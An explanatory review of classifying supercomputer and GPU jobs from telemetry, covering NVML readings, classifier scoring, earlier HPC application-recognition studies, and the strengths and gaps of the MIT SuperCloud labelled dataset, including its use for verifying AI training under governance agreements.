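# Machine-learning classification of supercomputer jobs from GPU telemetry

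## What GPU telemetry is and why anyone would classify jobs from it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations in parallel. Supercomputers use GPUs for physical simulation and, increasingly, for training and running AI models. GPU telemetry is the set of readings a GPU reports while it works, such as how much of the time it is busy, how much memory programs have reserved and how much power it draws. These readings contain none of the program's code or data, but different kinds of program produce different patterns in them. Researchers have therefore trained machine-learning classifiers to identify the kind of program from these patterns, often using logs from MIT SuperCloud, a cluster at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

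### From the scheduler to the log file

People usually run a program on a supercomputer by submitting a job, which is one run of the program together with a request for processors, GPUs and time. Software called a scheduler starts the job when the hardware is free. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) describe in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* what happens after a job starts on their cluster, where each GPU node (one computer) has two NVIDIA V100 GPUs.

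Just before the job begins, the scheduler runs a script that starts the monitoring tool nvidia-smi. Every 100 milliseconds, the tool reads each GPU assigned to the job and appends a row to a file on the node's disk. Writing locally keeps the logging from slowing down the file system that all users share. When the job ends, another script stops the tool, and the file moves to central storage.

At that point the file does not show whose job it describes. nvidia-smi has no link to the scheduler, and two users may each be using one of the two GPUs in a node. The MIT team had to add the job ID and node name to each trace afterwards. They also deleted job names and replaced job, user and node IDs with scrambled codes, which are consistent across the dataset so that records can still be linked.

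Each GPU produces its own series, so a job that ran on eight GPUs has eight series with the same job ID. Other centres log similar data less often. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers a month of readings from every compute node of Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national research centre. The readings were taken every ten seconds, a hundredth of the SuperCloud rate.

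### What each reading measures

According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, nvidia-smi gets its numbers from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the software interface the host computer uses to read a GPU's state. The table lists the readings that matter for classification, with definitions from the *nvmlUtilization_t* and *Device Queries* pages of NVIDIA's technical documentation.

| Reading | Unit | What it measures |
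|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a function running on the GPU) was executing |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of the last sample period during which the GPU's main memory was busy with reads or writes |
| Memory used, memory free | bytes | How much of that memory programs have allocated, and how much remains |
| Power draw | milliwatts | Power going into the GPU and its associated circuitry, including memory |
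| Temperature | °C | Heat at a given sensor |
| SM clock, memory clock | MHz | Current speed of the processing cores (grouped into "streaming multiprocessors") and of the memory |
| PCIe throughput, sent and received | KB/s | Traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer over a 20-millisecond interval |

Memory utilization is the reading most likely to mislead. It measures how much of the time the GPU's memory is being read or written, not how full it is. A GPU can hold a large language model that fills nearly all its memory and still show a memory utilization of zero while it waits for a request. A program that occupies a tenth of the memory but reads through it constantly can push the figure towards 100%. The SuperCloud paper's field list describes it as "Percentage of memory utilized", which is easy to misread as the share of memory occupied. That share is memory used divided by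 total memory.

GPU utilization can also be misleading, because one small kernel running continuously produces a reading of 100% even if most of the chip is idle. Power draw is often a better indicator of how hard the GPU is working.

The readings also cover different lengths of time. Each utilization value covers between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product, so a log with ten rows a second repeats some values. Power is an instantaneous value on the V100 and the A100, but a one-second average on later data-centre GPUs such as the H100. The same program would therefore leave a smoother power trace on an H100 than on a V100, even if both GPUs drew power in the same way. PCIe throughput read once a second covers only 2% of the elapsed time. Some readings can be missing altogether, since NVML does not return overall utilization for a GPU that its operator has partitioned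 into several smaller virtual ones.

Studies differ in which readings they use. The SuperCloud classification data has seven, with no clocks or PCIe traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine, sampled once a second: the two utilizations, memory used, power, temperature, both clocks, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

### How a classifier learns, and how to score it

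Supervised classification fits a rule to examples whose answers are already known. Researchers first run programs of known kinds, record the series, and label each one, for example as "training" or "not training". They cut each series into windows, and the classifier makes one decision per window. From each window they compute features, which are summary numbers such as mean power. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced one-minute windows of 3,780 numbers to 28 features, which record how much each of the seven readings varies and how each pair varies together.

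An algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. Studies in this literature often use a random forest, which fits many decision trees, each to a random part of the data. A tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests ("is mean power above 300 watts?") that ends in a label, and the forest returns the label its trees produce most often. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees.

In the last step, the researchers test the fitted classifier on labelled windows that they kept out of the fitting, and count the errors. Tang and colleagues kept back a fifth of their data. Two windows from the same run look much alike, and so do two series from GPUs that worked on the same job. If one of the pair goes into the fitting data and the other into the test data, the score comes out too high. This overlap is called leakage, and Rahman and Tajdari guard against it by keeping all windows from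 a run on the same side of the split.

Several different numbers can summarise the errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 windows, of which 100 come from training runs, and the results are these:

| | Classifier answers "training" | Classifier answers "not training" |
|---|---|---|
| Actually training (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Actually something else (900) | 45 | 855 |

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (90 + 855) / 1,000 = 94.5%.
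- Precision is the share of "training" answers that are right: 90 / (90 + 45) = 66.7%.
- Recall is the share of real training windows that the classifier catches: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless windows that it wrongly flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R). For the "training" class it is 0.77. The same calculation for the "not training" class gives 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here 0.87.

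People usually quote accuracy, but it can be misleading when one class is much more common than the others. A classifier that labeled every job "not training" would be 90% accurate on this test. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.47, because macro-F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on how common training is in the test. If recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, but training makes up 1% of windows instead of 10%, precision falls from 67% to about 15%, and most alarms are false. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, 867 of 1,404 runs are training runs. A centre with a different mix of jobs should expect a different precision from the same classifier.

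A random forest can estimate the probability that a job is training, and its user chooses the threshold above which the job is classified as training. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for covert training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set it higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test. In closed-set classification, every test example belongs to a class that was also in the fitting data. An ordinary classifier cannot return "none of these", so if its classes are 26 neural networks, it will label a weather simulation as one of them. In open-world detection, which is harder and more realistic for most uses, the system must also handle kinds of workload that were not in the fitting data. It might flag them as unfamiliar, or it might classify them correctly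 at a broader level, such as "not training". Researchers approximate this setting with held-out tests, leaving a whole workload, GPU type or disguise out of the fitting data and then testing on it. A classifier with a high closed-set score can still score poorly on held-out tests.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

"Classifying AI workloads" can refer to at least three tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

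Tang and colleagues asked which of 26 neural network architectures a job was training. Every labelled job in their data is an AI training run, so the answer is useful to someone who already knows that the job is AI.

Knowing which model a job runs isn't enough to tell whether the job is training or inference, because the same model can do either on the same GPU. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each step runs data forward through the network, works backwards to compute how the weights should change, and then updates them. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass.

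Samsi and colleagues list, as a separate problem for future work, whether anonymised logs are enough to tell AI jobs from other kinds of computing. Testing this requires a dataset that also contains non-AI jobs, such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Some studies deliberately group inference with non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, classify only whether a GPU is training a model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which uses a power probe outside the GPU, instead separates training, inference and non-AI work into three classes.

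Trouble starts when a result for one question gets cited as an answer to another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that classifiers trained on datasets such as SuperCloud have reached 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training" across ten architectures. But the labelled SuperCloud jobs in the classification challenge are all AI training. A score on them measures how well a classifier tells one network from another, and cannot reveal how often it would mistake a fluid-dynamics simulation for training. (By coincidence or not, 95% is also the target that MIT set for entrants when it publicised the challenge.)

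### Why anyone would want the answer

Computing centres want to classify jobs because they run expensive hardware without knowing much about what their users do with it. On SuperCloud, Samsi and colleagues found that the median single-GPU job kept its GPU busy only 23% of the time, and that half of the two-GPU jobs had utilization close to zero. Users pick their own processors, which Siddharth Samsi calls "a lot of guesswork" in the MIT account. Someone may ask for the newest GPU when an older chip would do. If a centre could recognise the type of job from its first minutes, it could suggest better-suited hardware, schedule more tightly and save energy. It could also spot failing equipment and jobs that break the rules, such as the SuperCloud paper's examples of cryptocurrency mining and password cracking. A wrong answer does little harm in most of these cases, and most users have no reason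 to deceive the centre.

The other motive is AI governance, where the stakes are higher. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a verifier, such as a government, could check that nobody uses large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that violates agreed rules. In Shavit's design, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and inspectors compare it with the developer's records of the run. This design does not classify telemetry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight verification proposals, seven of which include some means of verifying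 chip activity, and name workload classification as one automated check.

Telemetry is attractive for this purpose because NVIDIA's GPUs already produce it and it does not expose a developer's weights or data. Under rules that allow inference but restrict large training runs, it could help a verifier tell the two apart. It could not show whether a given training run is permitted, because a beneficial model and a harmful one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, as Shavit points out. The operator also controls the software that delivers the readings and may have reason to falsify them. Ansari therefore rates workload classification as deployable today only in cooperative environments.

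## Recognising supercomputer applications before deep learning

Researchers had been identifying programs from their resource use for about a decade before MIT released the SuperCloud data. The programs were mostly scientific simulations running on CPUs, and none of the studies below included AI training as a class. These studies faced two problems that GPU classifiers also face: users run programs that are not in the training data, and a classifier fitted on one machine may not work on another.

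In this literature, an "application" is a program such as VASP, which calculates the properties of materials. Jobs that run the same program count as the same application, regardless of the user or input. Centres can't rely on a program's name to identify it, because users choose the name, and many keep the compiler's default, "a.out".

### Messages between processors

A large simulation usually splits the problem among many processes, which exchange results through a library called the Message Passing Interface (MPI). In a weather model, most messages pass between processes that handle neighbouring regions. Other algorithms need every process to exchange data with every other. A log of how much data each process sends to each of the others therefore gives clues about the algorithm.

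Peisert (2010), in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, wanted to know whether a job matched the purpose for which its user had been given computing time. Peisert trained the classifiers mostly on 64-processor runs and tested them on 256-processor runs. Treating each processor as a separate example worked badly, and none of the four algorithms ever recognised Cactus, one of the simulation codes. Results improved greatly when Peisert instead used one row of features per run, containing averages plus figures for the first two processors. The first processor usually coordinates the others, and the second is typical of the rest. Two of the algorithms then classified eight of nine runs correctly.

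Nine runs is a very small test, and three of them came from the same program with different settings. A tenth run came from Hypre, a program with no training examples. Peisert writes that no algorithm identified it, but the paper's results table lists two that did.

In *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) classified 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs. A random forest reached an average F1 score of 88.3%, and a Bayesian network, which models how the features depend on one another, reached 88.1%. A simpler model that treated the features as independent reached only 80.7%.

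These scores are for individual log entries, each of which describes one type of MPI call between two processes. They don't measure how often the classifier would identify a whole job correctly. Combining thousands of entries from one job might be much more accurate than using any single entry. However, the authors describe no step that kept entries from the same run on one side of the split, so leakage may have raised the scores.

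Most errors were between programs that do similar mathematics or share a library. PARATEC, a materials-science code, was the hardest program to recognise, with a recall of 63.1%, and the classifier confused it with VASP, among other programs. Whalen and colleagues expect a classifier that only has to name the type of computation to do much better, but they did not test this.

Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Taxonomist* that the MPI logging tool used in this work has to be linked into each program and can slow it by up to 5%. They cite a 2013 study by DeMasi, Samak and Bailey, who used the same tool to identify applications from performance data. A user with something to hide could leave the tool out, and a program that doesn't use MPI produces no messages to log. Peisert also warned that users could alter a program to imitate an authorised one, but expected the changes to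 slow it down, perhaps substantially.

### Power traces

Measuring power avoids these difficulties, since a meter between the computer and the wall socket needs nothing from the program. In *Application Power Signature Analysis*, Hsu, Combs and colleagues (2014) recorded 88 power traces from ten benchmark programs on four desktop-class machines, at one reading a second. They summarised each trace with a few statistics and used an algorithm to group similar traces. Of the 63 combinations of statistics they tried, the minimum and the median worked best.

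Hsu and colleagues judged the groupings by eye, so the study gives no accuracy figure, but it does show that a program's power signature can change with the way it is run. A memory benchmark running on one processor core fell into a different group from the same benchmark running on all cores. They concluded that two configurations on one machine can differ as much as two machines do. Dividing each trace by the machine's idle power, an obvious way to make machines comparable, made the groupings worse.

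The same group's follow-up, *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads* (Combs, Nazor and colleagues, 2014), did include a classifier. The group collected 255 traces from 13 workloads, again on four machines, and the classifier identified the workload with over 85% accuracy "even across platforms and configurations". But 225 of the traces came from two of the machines, so the figure mostly describes those two. Signatures were also more consistent within one machine than between machines, even when the input and the number of cores varied.

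Ates and colleagues later cited this work for the claim that power traces from different servers are "not consistently comparable", and concluded that the method would not scale to large systems. Combs and colleagues were less pessimistic, as they could still group traces from several machines accurately. When Ates and colleagues applied the method to their own data from a single supercomputer, it scored an F1 of 0.931 on 11 applications. This was the lowest score in their comparison, but respectable for a method that uses only one reading.

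*Recognizing HPC Workloads* (2021) repeated the power experiment on a standard set of benchmarks and found that accuracy also depends on how a program divides its work. The macro-F1 was 98% for versions whose threads share memory and 85% for versions that pass messages through MPI.

All of these signatures summarise a whole trace, which is a problem when a job does several things in turn. In *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads*, Granados, Probst and colleagues (2016) noted that such a signature cannot identify a new combination of known workloads. They proposed cutting the trace into phases and matching each phase separately.

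### Records that centres already keep

The experiments described so far used programs that the researchers had chosen. Gallo, White and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, instead used all 1,683,850 jobs longer than a minute that ran in 2014 on Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas.

Monitoring software on Stampede took readings from each node at the start and end of a job and every ten minutes in between. For each job, Gallo and colleagues used averages of processor use, memory, disk and network traffic over all its nodes and its whole duration. For some metrics they added a measure of how much the nodes differed from one another. To label the jobs, the centre took program file locations recorded by a separate tool and compared them with a list of 121 widely used applications. This identified the application for 969,641 jobs. The other 42%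 had no usable label because the file matched nothing on the list or because the user had started the program in a way the tool did not record.

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. One trained on 100,000 labelled jobs correctly classified 97% of another 100,000 jobs from 20 applications.

Two applications, VASP and the molecular simulator NAMD, made up half the jobs, so they dominate that average. Recall for individual applications, calculated from the paper's table of errors, was about 99% for VASP but only 77% for jobs labelled "Python". This isn't surprising, since Python is a programming language and those jobs could be doing almost anything. Other mistakes were between programs with similar purposes, such as the molecular simulators GROMACS and LAMMPS.

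Few readings were needed. A random forest using all the attributes also reached 97%, and one using only five still reached about 90%. The five were:

- clock ticks per instruction
- clock ticks per load from the processor's fastest cache
- the share of processor time spent in the operating system
- memory used
- how much memory use varied between nodes

A rather different set of five readings, including disk reads and network traffic, did about as well. Applications evidently differ in many ways, so a classifier can still work without some of the readings.

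Gallo and colleagues also ran the classifier on the unlabelled jobs, accepting an answer only if the classifier gave it a probability above a threshold. More than 85% of test jobs from the 20 known applications passed at a threshold of 0.9, but roughly 20% or fewer of the unlabelled jobs passed even at 0.8. Using 12 broad categories such as "molecular dynamics" instead of application names hardly raised the share of unlabelled jobs that passed, although that classifier also scored 97% on known applications.

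Gallo and colleagues infer that most unlabelled jobs are custom programs, and that their name-matching therefore misses few of the popular ones. I see no reason in their data to doubt that most are custom programs, but nobody knew which programs these jobs actually ran.

The experiment could not measure how many of the confident labels were correct, or how many of the rejected jobs were known programs behaving unusually.

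Gallo and colleagues also tried using a classifier trained on one machine to classify jobs on another, and report only "limited success", without figures. Features that described how readings changed over time transferred better than plain averages. They add that such a classifier is useful only if the two machines run similar applications.

Other studies used different records and less demanding tests. Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization and identification of HPC applications at leadership computing facility*, combined production logs of file access, computing and communication between nodes. Longoni, LaMothe and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing*, used ten of the meters that cloud companies use for billing, read every five seconds. They had to distinguish three engineering programs, each running a single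 scenario on the same pair of virtual machines. One program used only one of the machines, so the idle second machine was enough to identify it. A test like this can't separate a program's signature from that of one particular run.

### Taxonomist and the answer "unknown"

Ates and colleagues built Taxonomist, a system that can label an application as unknown instead of naming it. They developed it on Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, where monitoring software recorded 721 metrics every second on each node, covering memory, processors and the network.

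When a job ends, Taxonomist works through these steps for each of its nodes:

1. It discards the first and last 40 seconds, when the program is starting up or shutting down.
2. It reduces each metric to 11 statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, two measures of the distribution's shape, and five percentiles. With 721 metrics, that makes up to 7,931 features.
3. It passes the features to a set of classifiers, one per application, each trained to separate that application from all the others.
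4. It picks the application with the highest confidence. For a random forest, confidence is the share of trees that agree. If no application reaches 0.75, the answer is "unknown".

With one classifier per application, a centre can add an application without retraining the other classifiers. Ates and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 because it gave the best average score across tests with unfamiliar inputs and tests with unfamiliar applications. A higher threshold rejects more known applications when their input is new, and a lower one mislabels more unfamiliar applications as known ones.

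The training data came from 11 benchmarks and simplified scientific programs, each with three or four inputs. With every application and input present in training, the random forest scored a perfect 1.000, a test that the authors themselves call unrealistic. They then ran four harder ones:

| Left out of training | Correct answer | Score of a system that always answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| One input configuration | The application's name | Zero |
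| One of the 11 applications | "Unknown" for that application, names for the other ten | Very low |
| Five cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker | "Unknown" | Perfect |
| 58,366 ordinary jobs by 28 Volta users | "Unknown" | Perfect |

Taxonomist did well on the first test unless the threshold was above 0.9. In the second, it usually labelled the missing application "unknown", with the lowest scores for BT and SP, two equation solvers that behave alike. The second test's scores are inflated because ten of the 11 applications were still known. If all the classes were the same size, a classifier that never used the label "unknown" would still score about 0.89.

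The random forest was almost perfect on the last two tests, but the table shows why that is weak evidence. Together with the first two, these results show that Taxonomist can recognise its 11 applications without often mistaking other programs for them, but not that it can find a cryptocurrency miner. It labels both miners and ordinary research jobs "unknown", so a centre that investigated every "unknown" on Volta would have had to check tens of thousands of legitimate jobs. To pick out miners, the centre would need to train a classifier on them as a separate class and then count false alarms on ordinary jobs, a test that Ates and colleagues don't report.

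### One metric and two minutes

Ates and colleagues published part of their data, and *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues, 2021) showed that a recogniser needs only a little of it. The method averages one metric on each node between the 60th and 120th second of a run, rounds the result, and looks it up in a table of earlier runs. This involves no machine learning in the usual sense. The idea comes from Shazam, which identifies songs from short recordings.

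The best metric was the number of memory pages that programs have mapped to files. In a small example dictionary, a Fourier-transform benchmark has a value of 6,000 on each node and a grid solver has 6,100, for all three inputs. The benchmarks BT and SP have the same values when rounded to two significant digits, but a third digit separates them. If a value isn't in the dictionary, the application is treated as unknown.

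This scored an F1 of 1.0 when all applications and inputs were in the dictionary, as did three other memory metrics on their own. That is impressive for such a simple method, but if one rounded average can separate the 11 programs, they are easy to tell apart. A perfect score on them, including Taxonomist's, is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would handle the variety of programs at a real centre.

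Jakobsche and colleagues also ran stricter tests, some using only unfamiliar inputs and others using only unfamiliar applications. They acknowledge room for improvement on both. One of the programs, miniAMR, gives a different value for each input, so the dictionary can't recognise it on a new one. As the number of applications grows, more will share a value by chance, and the researchers leave open whether fingerprints would remain distinctive. The dictionary contains absolute values from one machine, and they did not try it on another.

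### ARcode and real production jobs

Li, Cook and Chen (2023), in *ARcode*, tested recognition on more varied jobs. They used 23,665 production jobs from Cori, a supercomputer at the US centre that later installed Perlmutter. The jobs came from 12 applications, lasted from one minute to about 48 hours, and used one to 2,048 nodes. About 42% of the application labels derived from users' job scripts were wrong, so Li and colleagues kept only jobs whose labels they considered accurate.

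ARcode uses three metrics: node power, instructions per clock cycle, and memory used. It shortens or stretches each metric's time series to 128 points, rescales the readings to lie between −1 and 1, and converts each one into an angle, φ = arccos(reading). It then builds a square image in which the pixel in row i and column j is cos(φᵢ + φⱼ), so each pixel combines the readings at two moments. The three images become the red, green and blue channels of one picture, and a convolutional neural network, then the standard type for image recognition, learns to classify it.

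When both methods had to name an application for every job, ARcode correctly identified 89.67% of jobs, compared with 93.81% for a random forest using Taxonomist's 11 statistics on the same three metrics. One possible reason is that rescaling removes the absolute level of power and memory from ARcode's images, while the forest's statistics retain it.

Li and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which ARcode leads by up to 18.87% at high confidence thresholds. Every job in that test belonged to a known application, so each "unknown" counted as an error. At a threshold of 1.0, a random forest's prediction is accepted only when all its trees agree, whereas neural networks often assign probabilities very close to 1. The same threshold is therefore much stricter for the forest, so the gap doesn't show that ARcode distinguishes applications better. A fairer comparison would let both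 methods reject the same share of jobs.

The pattern was similar when Li and colleagues removed one application from training. The random forest was more accurate at thresholds below 0.8, and ARcode was more accurate at thresholds above 0.8.

Because the image preserves the order of events, ARcode can also classify a job that is still running, but its accuracy on unfinished jobs varied widely. With the first quarter of the data, it recognised 77% of jobs running the weather model WRF but only 13% of those running the materials code Espresso. Random guessing among the 12 applications would be right about 8% of the time. For the chemistry program NWChem, accuracy fell from 90% on complete jobs to 47% when the last quarter of the data was missing. Two minutes of data were enough for benchmarks on Volta, but would probably not be enough for many real jobs.

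For ARcode, Li and colleagues used jobs from only one of Cori's two types of processor, because they expected the same application to produce quite different readings on the other. They report no results on other hardware.

One of the dictionary's designers has since switched from resource use to program files as evidence. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, argue that system noise and unfamiliar inputs can make resource use unreliable for identifying applications. They compare program files using "fuzzy" hashes, short codes that stay similar when a file changes slightly. On 92 applications, 19 of which were absent from training, they reached a macro-F1 of 90%. An outside verifier would depend on the operator for the hashes, which have to be computed on the machine where the program runs.

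## The MIT SuperCloud labelled dataset

Most of the studies above identified CPU programs, using labels from benchmarks or file names. The MIT SuperCloud data made it possible to study neural networks on GPUs, using jobs that the researchers had run themselves and so could label. These labelled jobs are a small part of a much larger log, and many of the figures quoted for "the SuperCloud dataset" describe the whole log.

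### The full log

The cluster, TX-GAIA, has 480 nodes without GPUs and 224 with them. Each GPU node has two 20-core Intel processors, 384 GB of main memory and two V100s with 32 GB of memory each. That makes 448 GPUs, although MIT reported nearly 900 when it announced the dataset in 2022.

Besides the GPU readings, Samsi and colleagues collected:

- each job's processor use, memory use and file traffic, every ten seconds
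- each node's load, memory use and file-system delay, every five minutes
- the scheduler's record of each job, with the resources requested, the start and end times and the exit status
- operations on the shared file system, such as opening and renaming files
- readings from sensors in the building, including power, temperature and humidity

The MIT team anonymised job, user and node IDs with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code that is impractical to reverse. They first added a secret string to each ID so that nobody could identify a user by running likely usernames through the same function. They replaced each node name with two codes, one for the rack and one for the node, so researchers can still tell which nodes share a rack. They also deleted job names and working directories, which protects users but removes the clues an outsider would need to work out what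 an ordinary job was doing.

*Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides et al., 2022) gives the download size as over 2.1 TB. According to MIT's README file, the dataset covers 460,497 jobs, of which 98,177 requested GPUs. Only about 3.5% of those GPU jobs are labelled.

### How the researchers made the labels

The MIT team ran well-known neural networks on the cluster and labelled the jobs by hand. A file in the download matches each job ID to the network it trained. These labels should be much more reliable than those inferred from users' scripts, which were wrong for about 42% of the jobs on Cori.

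The team took the networks from published code and trained them on public data. VGG, Inception and ResNet, which recognise objects in photographs, came from one set of TensorFlow benchmarks. The U-Nets, which output images, came from a weather-forecasting project. The language models BERT and DistilBERT came from the Hugging Face library and ran in PyTorch, a different software framework from TensorFlow. The team only fine-tuned these two, which means it continued training finished models on a narrower task. The four graph networks, which take molecules as input, came from another PyTorch library.

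The photograph networks differ from the language models in framework and training data as well as architecture. A classifier could therefore separate them by how TensorFlow reserves memory or how often the GPU waits for new images, without learning anything about architecture. Telling ResNet-50 from ResNet-101 is a better test of whether it has learned about architecture, because both networks came from the same benchmark code and used the same photographs.

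The labels also leave out settings such as batch size, the number of examples the network processes at once, so two jobs with the same label can have quite different power and memory readings.

### Ten families and 26 classes

Tang and colleagues list the jobs by family and, in a separate set of tables, by individual network:

| Family | Training data | Classes | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Radar and satellite images of storms | 9 | 1,431 |
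| VGG | Photographs (ImageNet) | 3 | 560 |
| Inception | Photographs (ImageNet) | 2 | 484 |
| ResNet | Photographs (ImageNet) | 6 | 463 |
| BERT | Text | 1 | 189 |
| DistilBERT | Text | 1 | 172 |
| SchNet | Molecules | 1 | 39 |
| DimeNet | Molecules | 1 | 33 |
| NNConv | Molecules | 1 | 32 |
| PNA | Molecules | 1 | 27 |
| Total | | 26 | 3,430 |

VGG has three classes because the team ran versions with 11, 16 and 19 layers. ResNet has six, covering three depths and some revised designs.

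The nine U-Net classes have names such as U3-32 and U5-128, with one class for each combination of a first number (3, 4 or 5) and a second (32, 64 or 128). The numbers presumably give the depth of the network and the number of filters in its first layer. The nine networks have the same basic design and training data, and differ only in size.

Mistaking U4-64 for U4-128 lowers accuracy over the 26 classes as much as mistaking a U-Net for BERT. A centre that wants to match jobs to hardware might not care about the first mistake, so this measure can make a classifier look worse than it would be in practice. Accuracy over the ten families can make a classifier look better than it is. U-Nets make up 42% of the jobs, so a classifier that always predicted "U-Net" would be right 42% of the time.

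The dataset has few jobs for each of the four graph networks. Holding back a fifth of the data for testing would leave only about five to eight test jobs per network, so their individual scores are unreliable.

### From jobs to challenge data

Every series takes the label of its job. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) counted 19,481 labelled series, an average of 5.7 per job. By contrast, 85% of users' own GPU jobs in Samsi and colleagues' analysis used a single GPU.

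To make the files for the Workload Classification Challenge, Tang and colleagues kept the series that lasted at least about a minute and cut one window from each. They did this seven times, producing seven datasets:

- one with the first 60 seconds of each series
- one with the middle 60 seconds
- five with 60 seconds from a random point

Each dataset has between 17,719 and 18,238 windows. Each window has 540 rows, one per time step, and seven columns, one per sensor: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory free, memory used, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power. Free and used memory add up to roughly the GPU's total memory, which is the same for every V100 in the cluster, so only about six of the seven columns are independent. The labelled jobs also have CPU time series, but these are not in the challenge files.

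At ten readings a second, 540 readings take 54 seconds. Tang and colleagues describe the windows as "approximately 60 seconds", so either the windows are slightly shorter than that or the logger recorded only nine readings a second.

Tang and colleagues put 80% of the windows in each dataset into a training set and 20% into a test set. They don't state whether they kept series from the same job together, but the counts suggest that they did not, because the training set is within one window of 80% of the total in all seven datasets. Jobs have different numbers of GPUs, so a split by whole jobs would rarely come that close to 80% in one dataset, let alone all seven.

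A split by series would allow the leakage described earlier. The challenge files contain the readings, a class number and the name of the network, but no job ID, so splitting by job requires going back to the raw labelled logs, where the IDs are available.

Combining the datasets, which the challenge rules allow, could also mix training and test data. Each dataset has its own training and test sets, so a series in one dataset's training set could be in another's test set unless MIT assigned each series to the same side every time.

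### Figures that disagree

The documents differ on several basic figures for the labelled data. The differences are too small to change what the data can be used for, but they matter to anyone trying to reproduce a result.

MIT's README gives 3,425 labelled jobs in the text, but the table beneath it adds up to 3,430. Tang and colleagues also give 3,430, but their table of families adds up to 3,431. That table lists 464 ResNet jobs, which is probably a typing error, because their six ResNet classes add up to 463, as in the README. Samsi and colleagues had reported 6,000 labelled jobs in 2021 and expected the number to grow. The later papers don't explain the drop. Samsi and colleagues also named ResNet-200, which is not among the 26 classes.

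**BERT and DistilBERT.** Tang and colleagues list 189 BERT and 172 DistilBERT jobs in their table of families, but 185 and 241 in their table of individual networks. The second pair is almost certainly a copying error, because the same two numbers appear in the first row of the VGG and Inception table, as the counts of VGG11 and Inception3 jobs. The first pair also matches the README and gives the right total.

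Tang and colleagues give the size of the labelled data as about 2 GB, while Weiss and colleagues give about 65 GB for the labelled GPU series. The smaller figure may cover only the seven challenge datasets, which contain about 471 million readings in total and would take up 1.9 GB at four bytes per reading. The 65 GB would then be the complete series before windows were cut from them. Neither paper confirms this.

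### What the labelled jobs leave out

The labelled jobs are all AI training runs. The full log also includes inference, according to the README, but none of it is labelled.

The labelled data contains only AI training jobs, even though MIT's challenge website describes separating these from traditional supercomputer jobs as a "natural machine learning task". The almost 95,000 unlabelled GPU jobs can't be used as non-AI examples, because many of them are AI jobs too and would be mislabelled.

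The labelled dataset contains no large generative models. BERT and DistilBERT analyse text rather than write it, and they are far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. None of the labelled models was big enough to need splitting across many GPUs. Training a large language model involves such splitting, which changes how each GPU computes and communicates.

Every labelled series comes from a V100 on one cluster, so researchers can't use the data to test whether a classifier transfers to another GPU model. NVIDIA has since released the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations of data-centre GPUs.

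Finally, the researchers ran published code in the ordinary way, so the readings show what training looks like when nobody is trying to disguise it.

To fill several of these gaps, Samsi and colleagues planned to add inference and machine-learning methods other than neural networks, and Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications. There is little sign that either happened. In Amazon's registry of open data, Samsi and colleagues promise annual updates, but the entry lists no later labelled release. The challenge code is still at its first version, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MIT Supercloud Data Center Challenge Workload Classification Challenge, v1.0*.

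*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent official account and describes over two million traces from about nine months of operation. It mentions labelled jobs but no additions to them. Other groups can't easily publish an improved version because the licence allows the data to be shared only unmodified and for non-commercial purposes.

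### Other public data

Several companies and computing centres have published larger logs designed for studying scheduling and failures. Microsoft's Philly traces cover 117,325 jobs on clusters used for training neural networks, and the Blue Waters supercomputer's log covers 10.5 million jobs. Both have one reading a minute. Alibaba's 2020 trace covers more than 6,500 GPUs over two months, with user and job names obscured. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) used this trace to predict job outcomes, not to identify models.

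The Perlmutter data used in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* comes with job metadata, but downloading it requires access to a US Department of Energy site.

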